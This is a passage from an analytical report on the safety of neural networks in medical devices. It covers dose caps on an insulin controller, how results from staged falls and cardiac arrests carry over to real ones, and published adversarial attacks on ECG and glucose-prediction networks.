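| Network with the cap | 86.84% |
| Tenfold overdosing, no cap | 0% |
| Tenfold overdosing with the cap | 78.22% |

Without the cap, the virtual patients spent all their time below 70 mg/dL, which would have killed real patients. With the cap, their results were only about four percentage points worse than with the reactive model alone. This is strong evidence that the cap protects against a crude overdose.

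However, the team's goal was to keep patients below 70 mg/dL for less than 4% of the time, and the paper doesn't give that figure for the capped attack. The patients were out of range for nearly 22% of the time. If most of that was high glucose, the result is good, but if a quarter of it was low glucose, the system missed the target. The team chose extreme attacks because they do the most damage when nothing limits them. They may not do the most damage under a cap, since a model could make smaller errors at worse moments without reaching the cap.

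The cap preserved most of the network's advantage over the reactive model in adults and children, but removed nearly all of it in adolescents. The network alone raised adolescents' time in range from 81.98% to 85.23%; with the cap, it rose only to 82.38%.

Seven people used GlucOS in real life, but only one, whom the paper calls Bob, used it to deliver insulin. He began with the reactive model in November 2023 and switched fully to the network on 31 January 2024. The paper reports one week of results. His time in range was 97.2%, up from 96.3%, and his time below 70 mg/dL fell from 0.67% to zero. The increase in time in range is about an hour and a half over the week, for one person whose diabetes was already under excellent control, so it is almost no evidence of whether the network helps.

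The two programs that set Bob's doses agreed 33.0% of the time. The pump followed the network 39.9% of the time and the reactive model the remaining 27.1%. The limit was therefore a regular part of his treatment, even though nobody had tampered with the network. A trial of the network alone would have tested a different treatment from the one he received.

The other six were students who used only the app's warnings of low glucose. The app fits a straight line to the last 20 minutes of readings and extends it 15 minutes ahead. Over two months, the students' average time below 70 mg/dL fell from 2.7% to 1.6%, or from about 39 minutes a day to 23, and all six improved. The paper reports no comparison group, so some of the improvement may have come from the attention of being in a study. These results support the warnings but don't test the network or the cap.

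### What GlucOS takes on trust

The team assumes that the glucose sensor, its driver, the pump hardware and the phone's operating system work correctly and that nobody has tampered with them. Sha's version of Simplex needs similar assumptions, since the simple part has to run on time and be protected from faults in the complex part.

The biggest of these assumptions is that the sensor is accurate. The network and the reactive model both use its readings, so a bad sensor can make the controller and the limit fail at once. Suppose the user's glucose is 80 mg/dL but the sensor reads 250. The reactive model would order too much insulin, and the cap would allow up to three units more. The proofs don't cover this case because the error is far outside the manufacturer's bounds.

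### Neural networks in insulin systems since 2024

*Adding AI to Artificial Pancreas Enhances Efficiency, Study Finds* (University of Virginia, 2024) describes a trial in which a neural network controlled the insulin of 15 adults during a 20-hour hotel stay. They spent 86% of the time in the target glucose range, compared with 87% under the conventional algorithm, and the network needed a sixth of the computing power. Venugopalan and colleagues wrote in 2024 that no automated insulin system used deep neural networks, but that was already out of date for research systems.

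A smaller network called AIDANET later dosed six adults during a week of ordinary life. Al-Dhaleai and colleagues report that the adults' time in range was 66.4%, up from 63.3% with their usual commercial systems. *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems* gives 67.7% when meals were not announced. Engineers had trained the network to imitate an existing algorithm, and 99% of its small doses were within 0.032 units of what that algorithm would have given. This comparison is reassuring, but it isn't available for a network meant to dose better than all earlier methods.

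Products on the market still seem to fit the 2024 statement. *Automated insulin delivery in older adults with type 1 diabetes* (Galeano, Mobilia and colleagues, 2026) sorts commercial systems into three main classes. Some forecast glucose with a mathematical model of the body, some use a feedback formula like the one in GlucOS's reactive model, and some use graded rules that imitate a clinician's reasoning. Most recent systems forecast glucose, and some of these add fixed safety rules. The review doesn't state outright that no product contains a neural network, and a manufacturer could put a small one inside a proprietary algorithm without changing the system's class.

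Researchers are also putting limits around more complicated models. *Interpretable Language Model for Closed-Loop Type 1 Diabetes Control* (2026) describes language models that propose a dose and write a reason for it. Ordinary code then checks each dose against limits on active insulin, on how fast glucose is changing and on what the patient may receive. The paper explicitly doesn't count the written reason as evidence of safety. A major attraction of this approach is that a cap works the same way for a small network as for a language model with eight billion parameters, which a solver probably couldn't verify.

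### Why detectors are harder to contain

An insulin controller has a moderately safe default, the reactive model's dose, and the monitor can measure how far the network's dose differs from it. A cardiac arrest detector has no such default, because calling for help and not calling can each be wrong. To overrule the network correctly, a monitor would need a rule for recognising an arrest, and nobody has managed to write one.

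Simple checks can still stop false alarms. A designer can put several gates in a row, as in the Pixel Watch, and require every gate to give a positive result. If the second and third gates each stop nine in ten of the false triggers that reach them, only one in 100 gets through. But a later gate can't bring back a real event that an earlier one has rejected. If three independent gates pass 95%, 90% and 90% of real events, the share that gets through all three is

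0.95 × 0.90 × 0.90 = 0.77

The system therefore misses 23% of events, although no single gate misses more than 10%. If the gates aren't independent, the share of events it detects can be anywhere from 75%, when no two gates miss the same event, to 90%, when the gates' misses overlap as much as possible. Only a test of the whole sequence can show where a product lies in this range.

Gates side by side have the opposite effect. If a positive result from any one of the same three gates were enough, independent gates would miss only 0.05 × 0.10 × 0.10 of events, or one in 2,000, but each gate would add its own false alarms. A designer could use this arrangement to imitate Simplex by adding a simple rule to a learned fall detector, such as "sound an alarm after a hard impact and two minutes without movement". The network could then add alarms but not suppress the rule's, so the device would catch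 at least as many falls as the rule alone. It would also produce at least as many false alarms as the rule alone, and the rule wouldn't detect somebody who slides slowly from a chair.

A designer could also limit how often a watch calls for help. A limit of one automatic call a month would hold even a badly broken detector to 12 false calls per user-year. That is still 900 times the rate Google reports from its customers, so the limit would help only if the detector malfunctioned severely. It would block a call for a second emergency in the same month. A rule against inflating an airbag vest while the rider is stopped would prevent some accidental inflations but leave the rider unprotected when a car hits them at a red light.

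### Checks while the device is working

Some devices are designed to detect when their own output is unreliable. The first check is of signal quality, as the FDA requires for pulse software on the wrist. This works well when a loose strap makes the signal noisy, but less well when the emergency itself looks like a bad signal. A watch on a table and a watch on somebody in cardiac arrest both receive light without a pulse, so a strict quality check could discard recordings of cardiac arrest.

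Another check looks for unfamiliar inputs. A common method summarises the training data, measures how far each new input lies from it and rejects anything beyond a threshold. An insulin system that takes a reading every five minutes processes 288 a day, so a check that wrongly rejects one reading in 1,000 would interrupt it about every three and a half days. The method also works poorly for emergencies, because they are unusual. If the developers had few real falls to train on, a real fall may look unfamiliar, and a detector that stays silent on unfamiliar inputs would miss it. The method also accepts wrong readings from a slowly drifting sensor, because they look normal.

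Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, try to measure how much a change of setting weakens a safety guarantee. They calculate the chance that a system behaves safely, allowing for a range of errors in what it perceives. They then collect data in the new setting and estimate the probability that the errors there still fall within that range. To use invented numbers, the result might be a 99% chance of safe behaviour, with 70% confidence that this figure applies in the new setting. In two simulated control tasks, the method reliably distinguished familiar conditions from changed ones. It could help a manufacturer decide whether to sell a device to a new group of patients. However, it needs recordings from the new setting and runs offline, so it couldn't warn a wearer that today's readings are unusual.

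Insulin systems can also check a forecast before acting on it. *Integrating Neural Differential Forecasting with Safe Reinforcement Learning for Blood Glucose Regulation* (2025) describes a learned controller with conformal checks on every dose. Conformal methods use a model's past errors to put a margin around each new forecast. About 95% of true values should fall inside a 95% margin, as long as new data resemble the old. The software can refuse a dose if any value within the margin is dangerously low. The paper reports that these checks made glucose control considerably safer and more stable. But at 288 forecasts a day, a 95% margin would miss the true value about 14 times a day, and the misses would probably cluster on unusual days, when the user most needs the check.

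GlucOS gives real-world figures for a check of this kind, which it calls a biological invariant. The app calculates how fast the user's glucose should be falling, given the recent doses, and compares this with the sensor readings. If glucose is falling at least 30 mg/dL per hour faster than expected, the app stops delivering insulin. If this lasts more than two hours, the app alerts the user and hands over control.

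In 90 days of Bob's data from 2024, the check was triggered 9.0% of the time, or about two hours a day. There were 49 episodes of at least half an hour, and the longest lasted 65 minutes. Bob and the researchers reviewed one week and found five such episodes, all caused by exercise. The check therefore picked up real changes in how his body responded to insulin, which the dosing formulas don't model. The paper doesn't report how many dangerous drops the check missed. The check also can't react until glucose is already falling too fast, by which time the insulin is in the body, and it relies on the same sensor as the rest of the system.

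After a failed check, the device still has to do something. Bagheri and colleagues require an insulin controller to "interrupt in a safe way" when it can't guarantee trustworthy control. Venugopalan and colleagues found that stopping insulin isn't always safe, because a user with high glucose and little active insulin needs more. Handing control to the user works only if the user is awake and able to take over.

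Frequent handovers may also reduce the device's benefit. Al-Dhaleai and colleagues cite a one-year study of 368 children and adolescents using the MiniMed 780G pump, in which participants spent more time with their glucose in the target range if their pumps left automatic mode less often. The study can't show which caused which, since poor glucose control might make a pump leave automatic mode.

When an alarm rejects a signal as unusable, the effect is usually the same as a miss. Suppose 100 wearers have a cardiac arrest, and the watch rejects the signal in 20 cases and detects 72 of the other 80. The manufacturer could report a sensitivity of 90% on usable signals, but the watch would trigger a call for only 72 of the 100 people. Warning wearers in advance that the strap is too loose may prevent some of the 20 rejections, but once a wearer is unconscious, a message about poor signal quality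 helps only if somebody else sees it.

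## Whether results from staged emergencies hold in ordinary use

A detector can pass every test its developers set and still fail in somebody's home. The usual reason is distribution shift, a difference between the data used to build and test a component and the data it receives in use. Emergency detectors are especially prone to this because their developers have to stage most of the emergencies. For cardiac arrest, researchers have only begun to compare staged events with natural ones. The comparison is further along for falls, because sensors have recorded a couple of hundred real ones.

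### Acted falls and real ones

Collecting 100 real falls takes roughly 100,000 days of wear, so most developers ask volunteers to fall onto mats instead. In *Beyond Simulated Benchmarks*, Aderinola, D'Ascanio and colleagues (2026) measured how much this substitution affects detection. They used six methods to build fall detectors from accelerometer readings, training each on acted falls and testing it on other acted falls and on 150 real falls by 54 people. The real falls came from the FARSEEING collection, whose participants were 76 years old on average. For comparison, the team also trained each method on real falls and tested it on real falls by other people.

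The table gives F1 scores, which are the harmonic means of sensitivity and positive predictive value. A detector scores 1 only if it catches every fall and raises no false alarms.

| Method | Acted falls in training and test: F1 | Trained on acted, tested on real: F1 | Sensitivity in that test | Positive predictive value in that test | Real falls in training and test: F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
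| Mantis | 0.98 | 0.50 | 37% | 79% | 0.83 |
| MiniRocket | 0.96 | 0.50 | 36% | 89% | 0.80 |
| QUANT | 0.95 | 0.62 | 48% | 90% | 0.82 |
| WEASEL | 0.95 | 0.37 | 24% | 85% | 0.81 |
| MrSQM | 0.94 | 0.51 | 67% | 42% | 0.66 |
| FallLM | 0.74 | 0.67 | 67% | 68% | 0.64 |

The four methods that scored at least 0.95 on acted falls missed between 52% and 76% of real ones, though the alarms they did raise were usually correct. They had learned what an acted fall looks like and responded only to real falls that resembled one. A developer who chose by laboratory score would have picked Mantis, whose score fell by about half in use. FallLM did best on real falls despite having the lowest laboratory score.

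The positive predictive values would probably be lower at home, where falls are much rarer. Each 20-minute test recording contains a fall, whereas the estimate of 100,000 days for 100 falls means one fall every 1,000 days. Even after training on real falls, QUANT detected 80% of them and 84% of its alarms were correct, which is about one false alarm for every two hours of recording. If that rate held for eight active hours a day, the wearer would get three or four false alarms daily, and several thousand for each real fall.

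Some smaller studies are more encouraging about sensitivity. *A Large-Scale Open Motion Dataset (KFall) and Benchmark Algorithms* describes a network that caught 441 of 444 acted falls and wrongly flagged five of 507 other movements. *A Feature Engineering Method for Smartphone-Based Fall Detection* reports that, after retraining on acceleration data alone, the network caught 93.3% of real falls, but its specificity dropped to 73.3%. The move to real data mostly added false alarms. *Support Vector Machine Classifiers Show High Generalizability in Automatic Fall Detection* also reaches a favourable conclusion. But both this study and the KFall test used only 15 real falls, all from FARSEEING, so one more miss would lower the sensitivity by nearly seven percentage points.

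More careful staging may help. *Validation of accuracy of SVM-based fall detection system* describes a detector developed with laboratory falls that were designed to include the most common circumstances in which older people fall. The detector caught eight of ten real falls, with 0.05 to 0.15 false alarms an hour, or roughly one to four a day.

Older fall detectors, which compared sensor readings with fixed thresholds instead of using machine learning, also had trouble with real falls when tested in *Evaluation of Accelerometer-Based Fall Detection Algorithms on Real-World Falls*. The best of them detected about four in five real falls and raised 0.21 false alarms an hour. The study suggests that a single threshold may not suit people who differ in weight, age and illness.

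A few real recordings can narrow the gap considerably. When Aderinola and colleagues varied the number of real falls in the training data, the methods came close to their best performance with 28 to 56. With only two real falls, most methods detected few falls or none. By the same estimate of one fall per person every 1,000 days, a company could expect 28 falls from 1,000 wearers in about a month. It would still have to find out when each fall happened, and the wearers would have to be at similar risk of falling.

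### Shortcuts in the data

Detectors can also learn shortcuts, which are patterns that give the right answer in the training data for the wrong reason. People can read the patterns FallLM uses, so they can see one such shortcut. After training on acted falls, its 20 strongest signs of a fall all included an impact above 2.5 g. After training on real falls, some of the strongest signs had impacts between 1.8 and 2.5 g. The volunteers who acted the falls had hit the mat hard every time, so the detector learned to rely on hard impacts and missed people who fell more gently.

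Volunteers who act out falls know they are about to fall. *Fusing Biomechanical and Spatio-Temporal Features for Fall Prediction* (2025) argues that acted falls contain "intent-to-fall" cues and that frail older people move differently when they really fall. A network may learn to rely on these cues, and training it on more acted falls would only increase that reliance.

*Smartwatch-based detection of loss of pulse* describes an experiment in which researchers stopped the blood flow to the wrists of 20 healthy people with an inflatable cuff and trained a network on readings from a light sensor and an accelerometer. The network reached a sensitivity of 92.8% with both sensors and 89.1% with the accelerometer alone. An accelerometer doesn't measure blood flow, and the researchers found no clear trace of the heartbeat in its readings. The network was probably detecting the experimental setup,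 in which people sat with one arm in position under an ultrasound probe. The paper treats the result as evidence that movement data complement the light signal. They may well do so, but a person whose heart stops in daily life won't be sitting in that position.

### Movement and poor skin contact

Movement disturbs the light signal at the wrist, and a person who collapses moves a lot. *A machine learning model to detect falls mimicking cardiac arrest-related collapse* (Edgar, Ebrahimkheil and colleagues, 2026) notes that Google's pulse detector recognised only 31% to 53% of simulated arrests that involved motion. Its overall sensitivity of 67% therefore depends partly on how many of the staged arrests began with the wearer lying still. Nobody knows what proportion would match real arrests, because nobody has recorded how a large number of people behave when their hearts stop at home.

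The extreme case of poor skin contact is an unworn watch, whose signal resembles that of a cardiac arrest. The researchers who used the cuff recorded four hours of this and tested what happened if they left it out of the training data:

| Training data | Sensitivity | Specificity | False detections per hour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Includes an unworn watch | 92.8% | 97.1% | 1.0 |
| Leaves it out | 76.3% | 80.6% | 4.4 |

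A developer who had never thought of an unworn watch would also have left it out of the tests and seen none of this. The full version of the network made 0.3 to 0.5 false detections an hour on recordings of 15 people walking, cycling and doing other everyday things. That is fewer than in the laboratory, where the test included the unworn watch, but it would still mean seven to twelve a day for somebody who never took the watch off.

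Looser contact can cause misses too. Without a pulse, the light signal is mostly noise, and a filter that keeps only frequencies near the normal heart rate can make this noise look like a weak, regular pulse. The researchers found that the network can misclassify the filtered signal, which is a reason to test the filter and the network together.

### The DETECT wristband

DETECT, a Dutch research programme, is developing a wristband to recognise cardiac arrest and call for help. Its studies are the best available evidence on whether results from staged arrests hold for natural ones, because the team has used closely related versions of one algorithm in several settings. The algorithm is rule-based, meaning that people wrote its steps instead of fitting them to data, although they adjusted the settings after seeing patients' recordings.

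*Automated cardiac arrest detection using wrist-derived photoplethysmography during withdrawal of life-sustaining treatment* (Edgar, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) describes how the software detects cardiac arrest using photoplethysmography, which measures the pulse with light. The software works out how strong the patient's pulse signal has been over the past two hours. If the signal drops by 67%, it checks whether what remains still has the shape of a pulse. An alert starts if the signal stays weak and without that shape for a set number of seconds, and ends when enough normal pulses return.

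The team developed the algorithm on patients who were having a heart valve replaced, a procedure in which doctors briefly stop the circulation. The algorithm detected 98% of those stops. *Automated Cardiac Arrest Detection Using Wrist-Worn Photoplethysmography* (Edgar, Scholte and colleagues, 2026) describes the next study, DETECT-1b, of patients in whom doctors induced dangerous heart rhythms during treatment. HealthDay (2026), a medical news service, reports that 26 of the 49 patients had 59 such arrests between them. The wristband detected 92%, including all nine cases of ventricular fibrillation. There were nine false positives in about 125 hours.

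DETECT-1c was the first of these studies with natural deaths. The patients were in intensive care, and their doctors had decided to withdraw life-sustaining treatment because recovery was very unlikely. They wore the wristband until they died. The team adjusted the algorithm on data from 21 patients and then tested it on 23 others. The algorithm detected all 23 arrests, with a 95% confidence interval for sensitivity of 82% to 100%, and raised one false alert in 172.5 hours.

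These deaths were gradual. In the test group, half the patients lived for more than 37 minutes after treatment stopped, and the alert came a median of two and a half minutes before the pulse disappeared from the blood-pressure recording. The study accepted alerts up to 15 minutes early, which seems reasonable, since blood pressure at the time of the alert was typically too low to keep a person alive. Edgar and colleagues note that Google's detector assumes a rapid loss of pulse. Between 60% and 80% of arrests outside hospital involve heart rhythms that a defibrillator can't correct, and such arrests may follow a slow decline. DETECT-1c shows that a wrist sensor can detect this kind of arrest, at least in somebody who is sedated and still.

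*Out-of-hospital cardiac arrest detection by a wearable* describes the first reported case outside hospital. A 64-year-old man with an implanted defibrillator was cycling when his heart went into a dangerous rhythm. He fell off his bicycle, the implant shocked his heart back to normal, and he went home by himself. His wristband had recorded a clear pulse while he was cycling, then a sudden loss of pulse, and the fall eight to ten seconds later. When a data scientist ran the recording through the software afterwards, the pulse algorithm raised an alert that lasted 40 seconds, and a separate algorithm recognised the fall.

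This is only one arrest, but it suggests that movement doesn't always ruin the signal. The team plans to report the man's false alerts later, so the case doesn't yet show how the wristband would have behaved during the rest of his three weeks in the study. Researchers are also more likely to publish a single arrest that their software detected than one it missed.

Van den Beuken and colleagues, a separate Dutch team, tested a different algorithm with an ordinary Samsung watch during a natural death in hospital. They put the watch on an 82-year-old man with a severe brain haemorrhage about 50 minutes before he died, and the algorithm raised no false alarms in that time. It detected the arrest when his average blood pressure had fallen to 9 mmHg, although the hospital's light sensor still showed 28 beats a minute. This analysis, too, took place afterwards, because the team didn't want a live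 alarm to disturb the family.

### Why one false alert in 172.5 hours is hard to interpret

If the DETECT-1c rate held all year, a wearer would get about 51 false alerts. Google reports one false call per 75 user-years among its customers. The wristband's figure is thousands of times higher, mostly because the two studies counted different events.

Google counts calls that went out after the wearer had a chance to cancel. Customers cleared more than 98% of its check-ins, so there were at least 50 check-ins for each call, or at least one per 18 months of wear. DETECT counted alerts from the software itself, and its sedated patients couldn't cancel them. Comparing DETECT's alerts with Google's check-ins is fairer, and it reduces the gap from several thousandfold to less than a hundredfold.

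False alerts could be more or less common in ordinary use than in the study. The patients lay still, so their recordings had no disturbance from activities like cooking or typing, and an active person might get more false alerts. But the algorithm didn't use the accelerometer, which could rule out an arrest in somebody who is walking around. Very ill patients may also have a weaker pulse at the wrist. In two of the three false alerts across all the DETECT-1c groups, the green light signal was already weak, while the red and infrared signals still showed a pulse. A later version that uses all three signals might avoid such errors.

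### When the sensor or the software changes

DETECT-1c measured the effects of two software changes. In the first group of ten patients, the algorithm gave two alerts for brief drops in blood pressure that patients recovered from. The team extended the waiting time before an alert from 10 to 20 seconds, which removed one of these alerts and left the sensitivity at 100%. In the second group, some alerts stopped too early and started again. The team required ten normal pulses instead of four to end an alert, which cut alerts for recoverable drops from four to one and raised the sensitivity from 90% to 100%.

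These changes were sensible, and because the algorithm was rule-based, the team could explain what each one did. But the team measured their effect on the same patients whose recordings had suggested them, so the improvement may look larger than it is. Testing the final version on a separate group of 23 patients avoids this problem when judging that version alone. The test doesn't show how the earlier version would have done on the same group, so the size of the improvement remains uncertain.

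The patients wore the CardioWatch 287-2, which will need more changes before it becomes the finished product. *Design of the DETECT project* (Edgar, Ebrahimkheil et al., 2025) describes a new model, the 287-3, with a speaker, a cancel button and its own mobile connection. A heavier case or a different strap could alter how firmly the sensor sits on the skin, so some of the earlier evidence will apply to the new model only if the two models are shown to produce similar signals.

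The programme has one learned component, the fall detector from DETECT-2, and its staged tests were much further from ordinary life. Nineteen volunteers with a median age of 23, most of them active in sport, performed 567 falls on mats in a judo hall. When acceleration exceeds 3 g, a learned model classifies the movement around that peak as a fall or not. In the test group of six people, the detector caught all 120 sudden falls but only 52 of 59 soft ones, such as sliding off a chair. The 3 g threshold may be part of the reason, because falls that don't reach it are never passed to the model. The test also produced ten false alarms, all while people were clapping. Requiring ten seconds without movement after a detected fall reduced them to two.

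Given the results of Aderinola and colleagues, there is no good reason to expect 96% sensitivity from this model among 75-year-olds. Its sensitivity in this group is also difficult to check. *Real-world falls collected with a wearable multi-sensor and multi-domain setup* notes that the FARSEEING recordings come from a single sensor on the lower back, where an impact looks different from one at the wrist.

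### Who is missing from the recordings

*The Representation of Different Populations in Studies* (Schipper, Oumar Djibrillah and colleagues, August 2026) reviewed 186 studies that had checked light-based measurements from consumer wearables. Most concerned pulse rate. The median estimated share of participants was 0% for people over 65, for people with obesity, and for people with the two darkest skin types on the Fitzpatrick scale, which sorts skin by how it reacts to the sun. Only 35 of the studies reported skin type.

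Representation is a little better when all participants are pooled, with 20% being older adults and 14% having obesity. A few studies recruited many of these people and most recruited none. The reviewers had to estimate the shares from averages and rounded anything below one participant down to zero, so a zero may stand for a small expected share in a study of the median size, 30 participants. Reporting of skin type has improved, from 4% of studies in 2019 to 38% in 2025.

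The review shows that evidence is lacking for these groups, but not that the devices fail for them. DETECT has the same gap. Only one of the 44 patients in DETECT-1c had either of the two darkest skin types, which is too few to tell whether the detector works equally well for everyone.

*From Lab to Life* describes a fall-detecting airbag worn at the waist by people with Parkinson's disease or a history of stroke, groups that developers often leave out of testing. Detectors trained only on acted falls reached an F1 score of at most 0.86 on 32 real falls and 32 other movements from these people. Adding some of the real recordings to the training data raised the best score to 0.93. This gap is much smaller than the one Aderinola and colleagues found, perhaps because the airbag had more kinds of sensor. But the test contained as many falls as other movements, so it provides very little evidence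 of how often the airbag would inflate by mistake during a normal week.

Another team trained a detector on real falls that people with multiple sclerosis had at home. *Digital remote monitoring of people with multiple sclerosis* reports a sensitivity of 92%, with 0.65 false alarms a day. The recordings contained only 270 seconds of falling in more than two million seconds. Even this much data on real falls is rare for people with dementia. *The technological frontier in fall management for older adults with dementia* found wearable detectors with 95% to 100% accuracy on simulated falls, but researchers had tested most of them on healthy volunteers.

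Recordings of real falls can also be unrepresentative. *The FARSEEING real-world fall repository* reports that most of its falls come from groups at high risk and that older people living independently are under-represented. The latter group is the most likely to buy a watch with a fall detector.

### Readings that drop out of the count

A study can also make a detector look better by leaving out difficult readings. A watch with high sensitivity on usable signals, for example, can still miss many arrests. Smartwatch electrocardiogram apps can label a recording "inconclusive", and their accuracy looks higher if a study drops these recordings. The higher figure helps a doctor interpret a clear result, but a buyer needs to know how often a single recording gives a correct answer. If a racing heart makes a recording more likely to be inconclusive, the study will also exclude results from many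 of the people who most needed an answer.

An alarm's positive predictive value depends on which alerts researchers count as false. In DETECT-1b, the wristband raised 33 alerts when the patient had neither of the two rhythms that the study counted as an arrest. The researchers judged 24 of these clinically relevant and counted only the other nine as false. With 54 arrests detected, that gives a positive predictive value of 86%. If all 33 counted as false, it would be 62%.

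The researchers' choice is defensible because a doctor would want to know about a patient whose circulation is failing. An ambulance service might disagree if the patient had recovered by the time the crew arrived. Publishing both figures would let readers choose between them. HealthDay also reports that one patient accounted for twelve of the episodes, so either figure could be very different in another group of 49.

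The cuff experiment excluded the moments when blood flow was stopping or returning, because it was unclear how to label them. This gives the network cleaner examples to learn from, but a watch in ordinary use has to process those moments too. The 97.1% "accuracy" in the paper's abstract is actually the specificity.

DETECT-1c was stricter about late detection. When the software recognised an arrest in the second group three and a half minutes after the pulse had stopped, the team counted it as a miss. But the team excluded a patient whose wristband recorded no data. That makes sense in a study of the algorithm, although a customer whose wristband had the same fault would have no protection.

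### What daily wear still has to test

The best-confirmed staged result is that a light sensor on a still wrist can show the loss of a pulse. DETECT found this with induced arrests and again with natural deaths, and the cyclist's recording suggests that it can also work in somebody who was moving moments before. These findings make Google's use of a tourniquet more plausible, because the signal seems to disappear in a similar way whatever the cause. However, they don't establish the sensitivity of Google's network, which was trained on different recordings and runs only after a sudden drop in the pulse.

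Acted falls have transferred much less well to ordinary use. They seem to prepare a detector for hard falls, but it often misses soft ones. False-alarm rates measured in a hospital bed or a judo hall are the least useful results, because false alarms depend on what people do all day.

DETECT-3 is meant to measure false alarms in about 300 people who wear the wristband at home for two months each. The team will revise the software after every 25 participants and keep about 100 people for the final test, which would provide roughly 11 user-years of data. Even if none of those 100 people had a false alarm, the true rate could still exceed one every four user-years.

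Missed arrests are difficult to study because arrests are rare. DETECT-4b will address this by following about 200 people with implanted defibrillators for one to two years. The researchers expect 8% of them to have an arrest each year, hundreds of times the rate among ordinary watch owners, which should produce about 24 arrests. The implants will record most arrests whether or not the wristband detects them. Even so, if the true sensitivity is 95%, the confidence interval would run from 74% to 99%. The implants will also end many of these arrests within seconds, and they treat the rhythms that respond to a shock, so the study will provide less evidence about the slower arrests that are more common outside hospital.

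## Whether deliberate interference is a real danger

A loose strap or an unusual fall can mislead a detector by accident, but someone could also alter its signals on purpose. Security researchers have repeatedly made medical neural networks give wrong outputs, mostly by changing numbers in stored recordings. It is much less clear that anyone could do this to a device on a patient's body, or would bother to. This matters to manufacturers because some protections against tampering make a device less accurate.

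### How small changes add up

An adversarial input is one that somebody has altered, often slightly, so that a learned component gives a wrong output. A simple detector shows why a slight change can be enough. Suppose it multiplies each of 10,000 sensor readings by +1 or −1, adds the results and raises an alarm if the total exceeds 5. If the total for a recording is 0, random errors of 0.001 in every reading mostly cancel out and typically move the total by about 0.1. But if somebody chooses the sign of each 0.001 error to match its multiplier, every error raises the total, which reaches 10 and sets off the alarm.

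Neural networks are more complicated, but they can have the same weakness. *Decorrelative network architecture for robust electrocardiogram classification* notes that networks often do well on new data yet fail on familiar data that somebody has slightly altered.

Average accuracy is a poor measure of how well a classifier withstands deliberate interference, because testers usually measure it on unaltered recordings. An attacker deliberately looks for errors, however rarely they occur by chance. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of ECG Classification Based on Lipschitz Constraints* lists several classifiers of electrocardiograms (ECGs, recordings of the heart's electrical activity) with reported accuracies of 97% to 99%, but any of them could still fail on altered recordings. In *Lightweight MobileNetV1+GRU for ECG Biometric Authentication*, Rai and Kafley (2025) tested a network that identifies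 people by their ECGs. Its accuracy fell from 96.82% to as low as 0.80% under attack. The test was digital, used a method that requires full knowledge of the network, and involved no marketed device.

### From stored heart recordings to a real electrode

The best-known result on ECGs was published in 2020 and first appeared as a preprint, *Adversarial Examples for Electrocardiograms* (Han, Hu and colleagues, 2019). The researchers tested a network that had won a 2017 competition for detecting irregular heart rhythms from a single-lead ECG, the type that some smartwatches record. They had full access to the network and changed the recordings digitally. The network then gave a different diagnosis for 74% of the test recordings it had originally classified correctly.

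The altered recordings looked much like the originals to doctors. Two specialists compared 250 pairs of original and altered ECGs and judged that an average of 246.5 pairs showed the same diagnosis. When asked to pick out the altered recording, they were right 62% of the time, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Adding random noise to the altered recordings usually didn't restore the model's correct diagnosis, so these inputs weren't isolated cases.

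This is good evidence that the network relied on details that doctors ignore. It doesn't show that anyone could alter a watch's ECG while somebody was wearing it, and Han and colleagues didn't test a watch.

Ono, Sugawara and colleagues (2021) tried a physical version in *Application of Adversarial Examples to Physical ECG Signals*. They again had full knowledge of the network, having trained it themselves, and they connected extra hardware to the equipment recording a healthy volunteer's heart. In simulation, their two types of interference had changed the classification of 65% and 56% of heartbeats as intended. On the real equipment, 40 attempts over two minutes produced only about five extra false diagnoses with one type and three with the other. Even without interference, the classifier made more mistakes than that, mislabelling about 12 of the volunteer's 150 normal heartbeats.

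Better hardware might raise the success rate, and the researchers suggest several improvements. But they conclude that the attack needs physical access to the equipment and inside knowledge of the classifier, and that a specialist looking at the trace could notice it. The study did not involve any marketed device.

### False glucose readings

Later research has paid more attention to the connections between devices. *Systematically Assessing the Security Risks of AI/ML-enabled Connected Healthcare Systems* (Elnawawy, Hallajiyan and colleagues, 2024) examines an attack on a network that predicts blood glucose. The attacker can change the readings from a glucose sensor and see other data on the patient's phone, but doesn't know how the network works. The attacker tries to make the system treat normal or low glucose as high, so that it recommends too much insulin. For some patients, this succeeded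 with up to 100% of the readings.

The experiment was entirely digital, although the paper calls this a practical attack on a glucose system. The team altered a public dataset from six patients and used a published network as a stand-in for a commercial app whose algorithm is secret. They assumed that an attacker could access the sensor data, based on earlier reports of weaknesses in wireless connections, but didn't demonstrate it.

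The false readings were also high, so the network didn't need any special weakness to predict high glucose. A formula written by hand would probably have made much the same mistake. The study therefore shows how much a dosing system depends on its sensor, but provides less evidence about whether a learned component makes the problem worse.

Members of the same team and others assessed 15 marketed devices in *Systems-Theoretic and Data-Driven Security Analysis in ML-enabled Medical Devices* (Mitra, Hallajiyan and colleagues, 2025). They report that 11 were susceptible to false data, with possible consequences ranging from loss of vision to death. The attacker they consider gets in through other equipment that supplies or carries the device's data. They arrived at the figure of 11 by matching published weaknesses in such equipment with published attacks on similar learning methods. They didn't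 attack the devices, and for at least seven of them they had to guess the manufacturer's learning method. The figure is best read as a count of devices that need closer examination.

The paper also reviews the summaries that manufacturers submitted to the FDA. For more than 65% of devices with a learned component, the summary either didn't describe a security assessment or described one that the researchers considered inadequate. Some manufacturers may have done more than they published, and recent summaries mention security more often.

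### Easier ways to do harm

Many security specialists doubt that adversarial inputs deserve much attention. Someone who can tamper with a medical device usually has easier ways to cause harm than misleading its network. Mitra and colleagues mention a recall of more than 64,000 insulin pumps because an unauthorised person nearby might have been able to connect wirelessly and control insulin delivery. An attacker with that access wouldn't need to deceive a learned component, so even a perfectly robust network wouldn't protect the patient. They also state that the automated insulin systems on the market in 2025 didn't use machine learning, so the pumps were at risk without it.

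*Adversarial Machine Learning for Social Good* (2023) adds that researchers usually attack a neural network by itself, while a real attacker has to get through the whole system around it. Researchers also tend to keep their changes too small to notice, which real attackers don't have to do. On this view, manufacturers should spend their money on secure connections, software updates and control over who can give a device commands, because these protect against simple attacks as well as sophisticated ones.

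Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, support this view with a calculation. Let A be the accuracy of an ordinary model, p the share of its inputs that attackers have altered, and z the accuracy lost by making the model robust. Assume that every attack succeeds against the ordinary model, that none succeeds against the robust one, and that all errors are equally costly. The two models then do equally well when

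z = p × A

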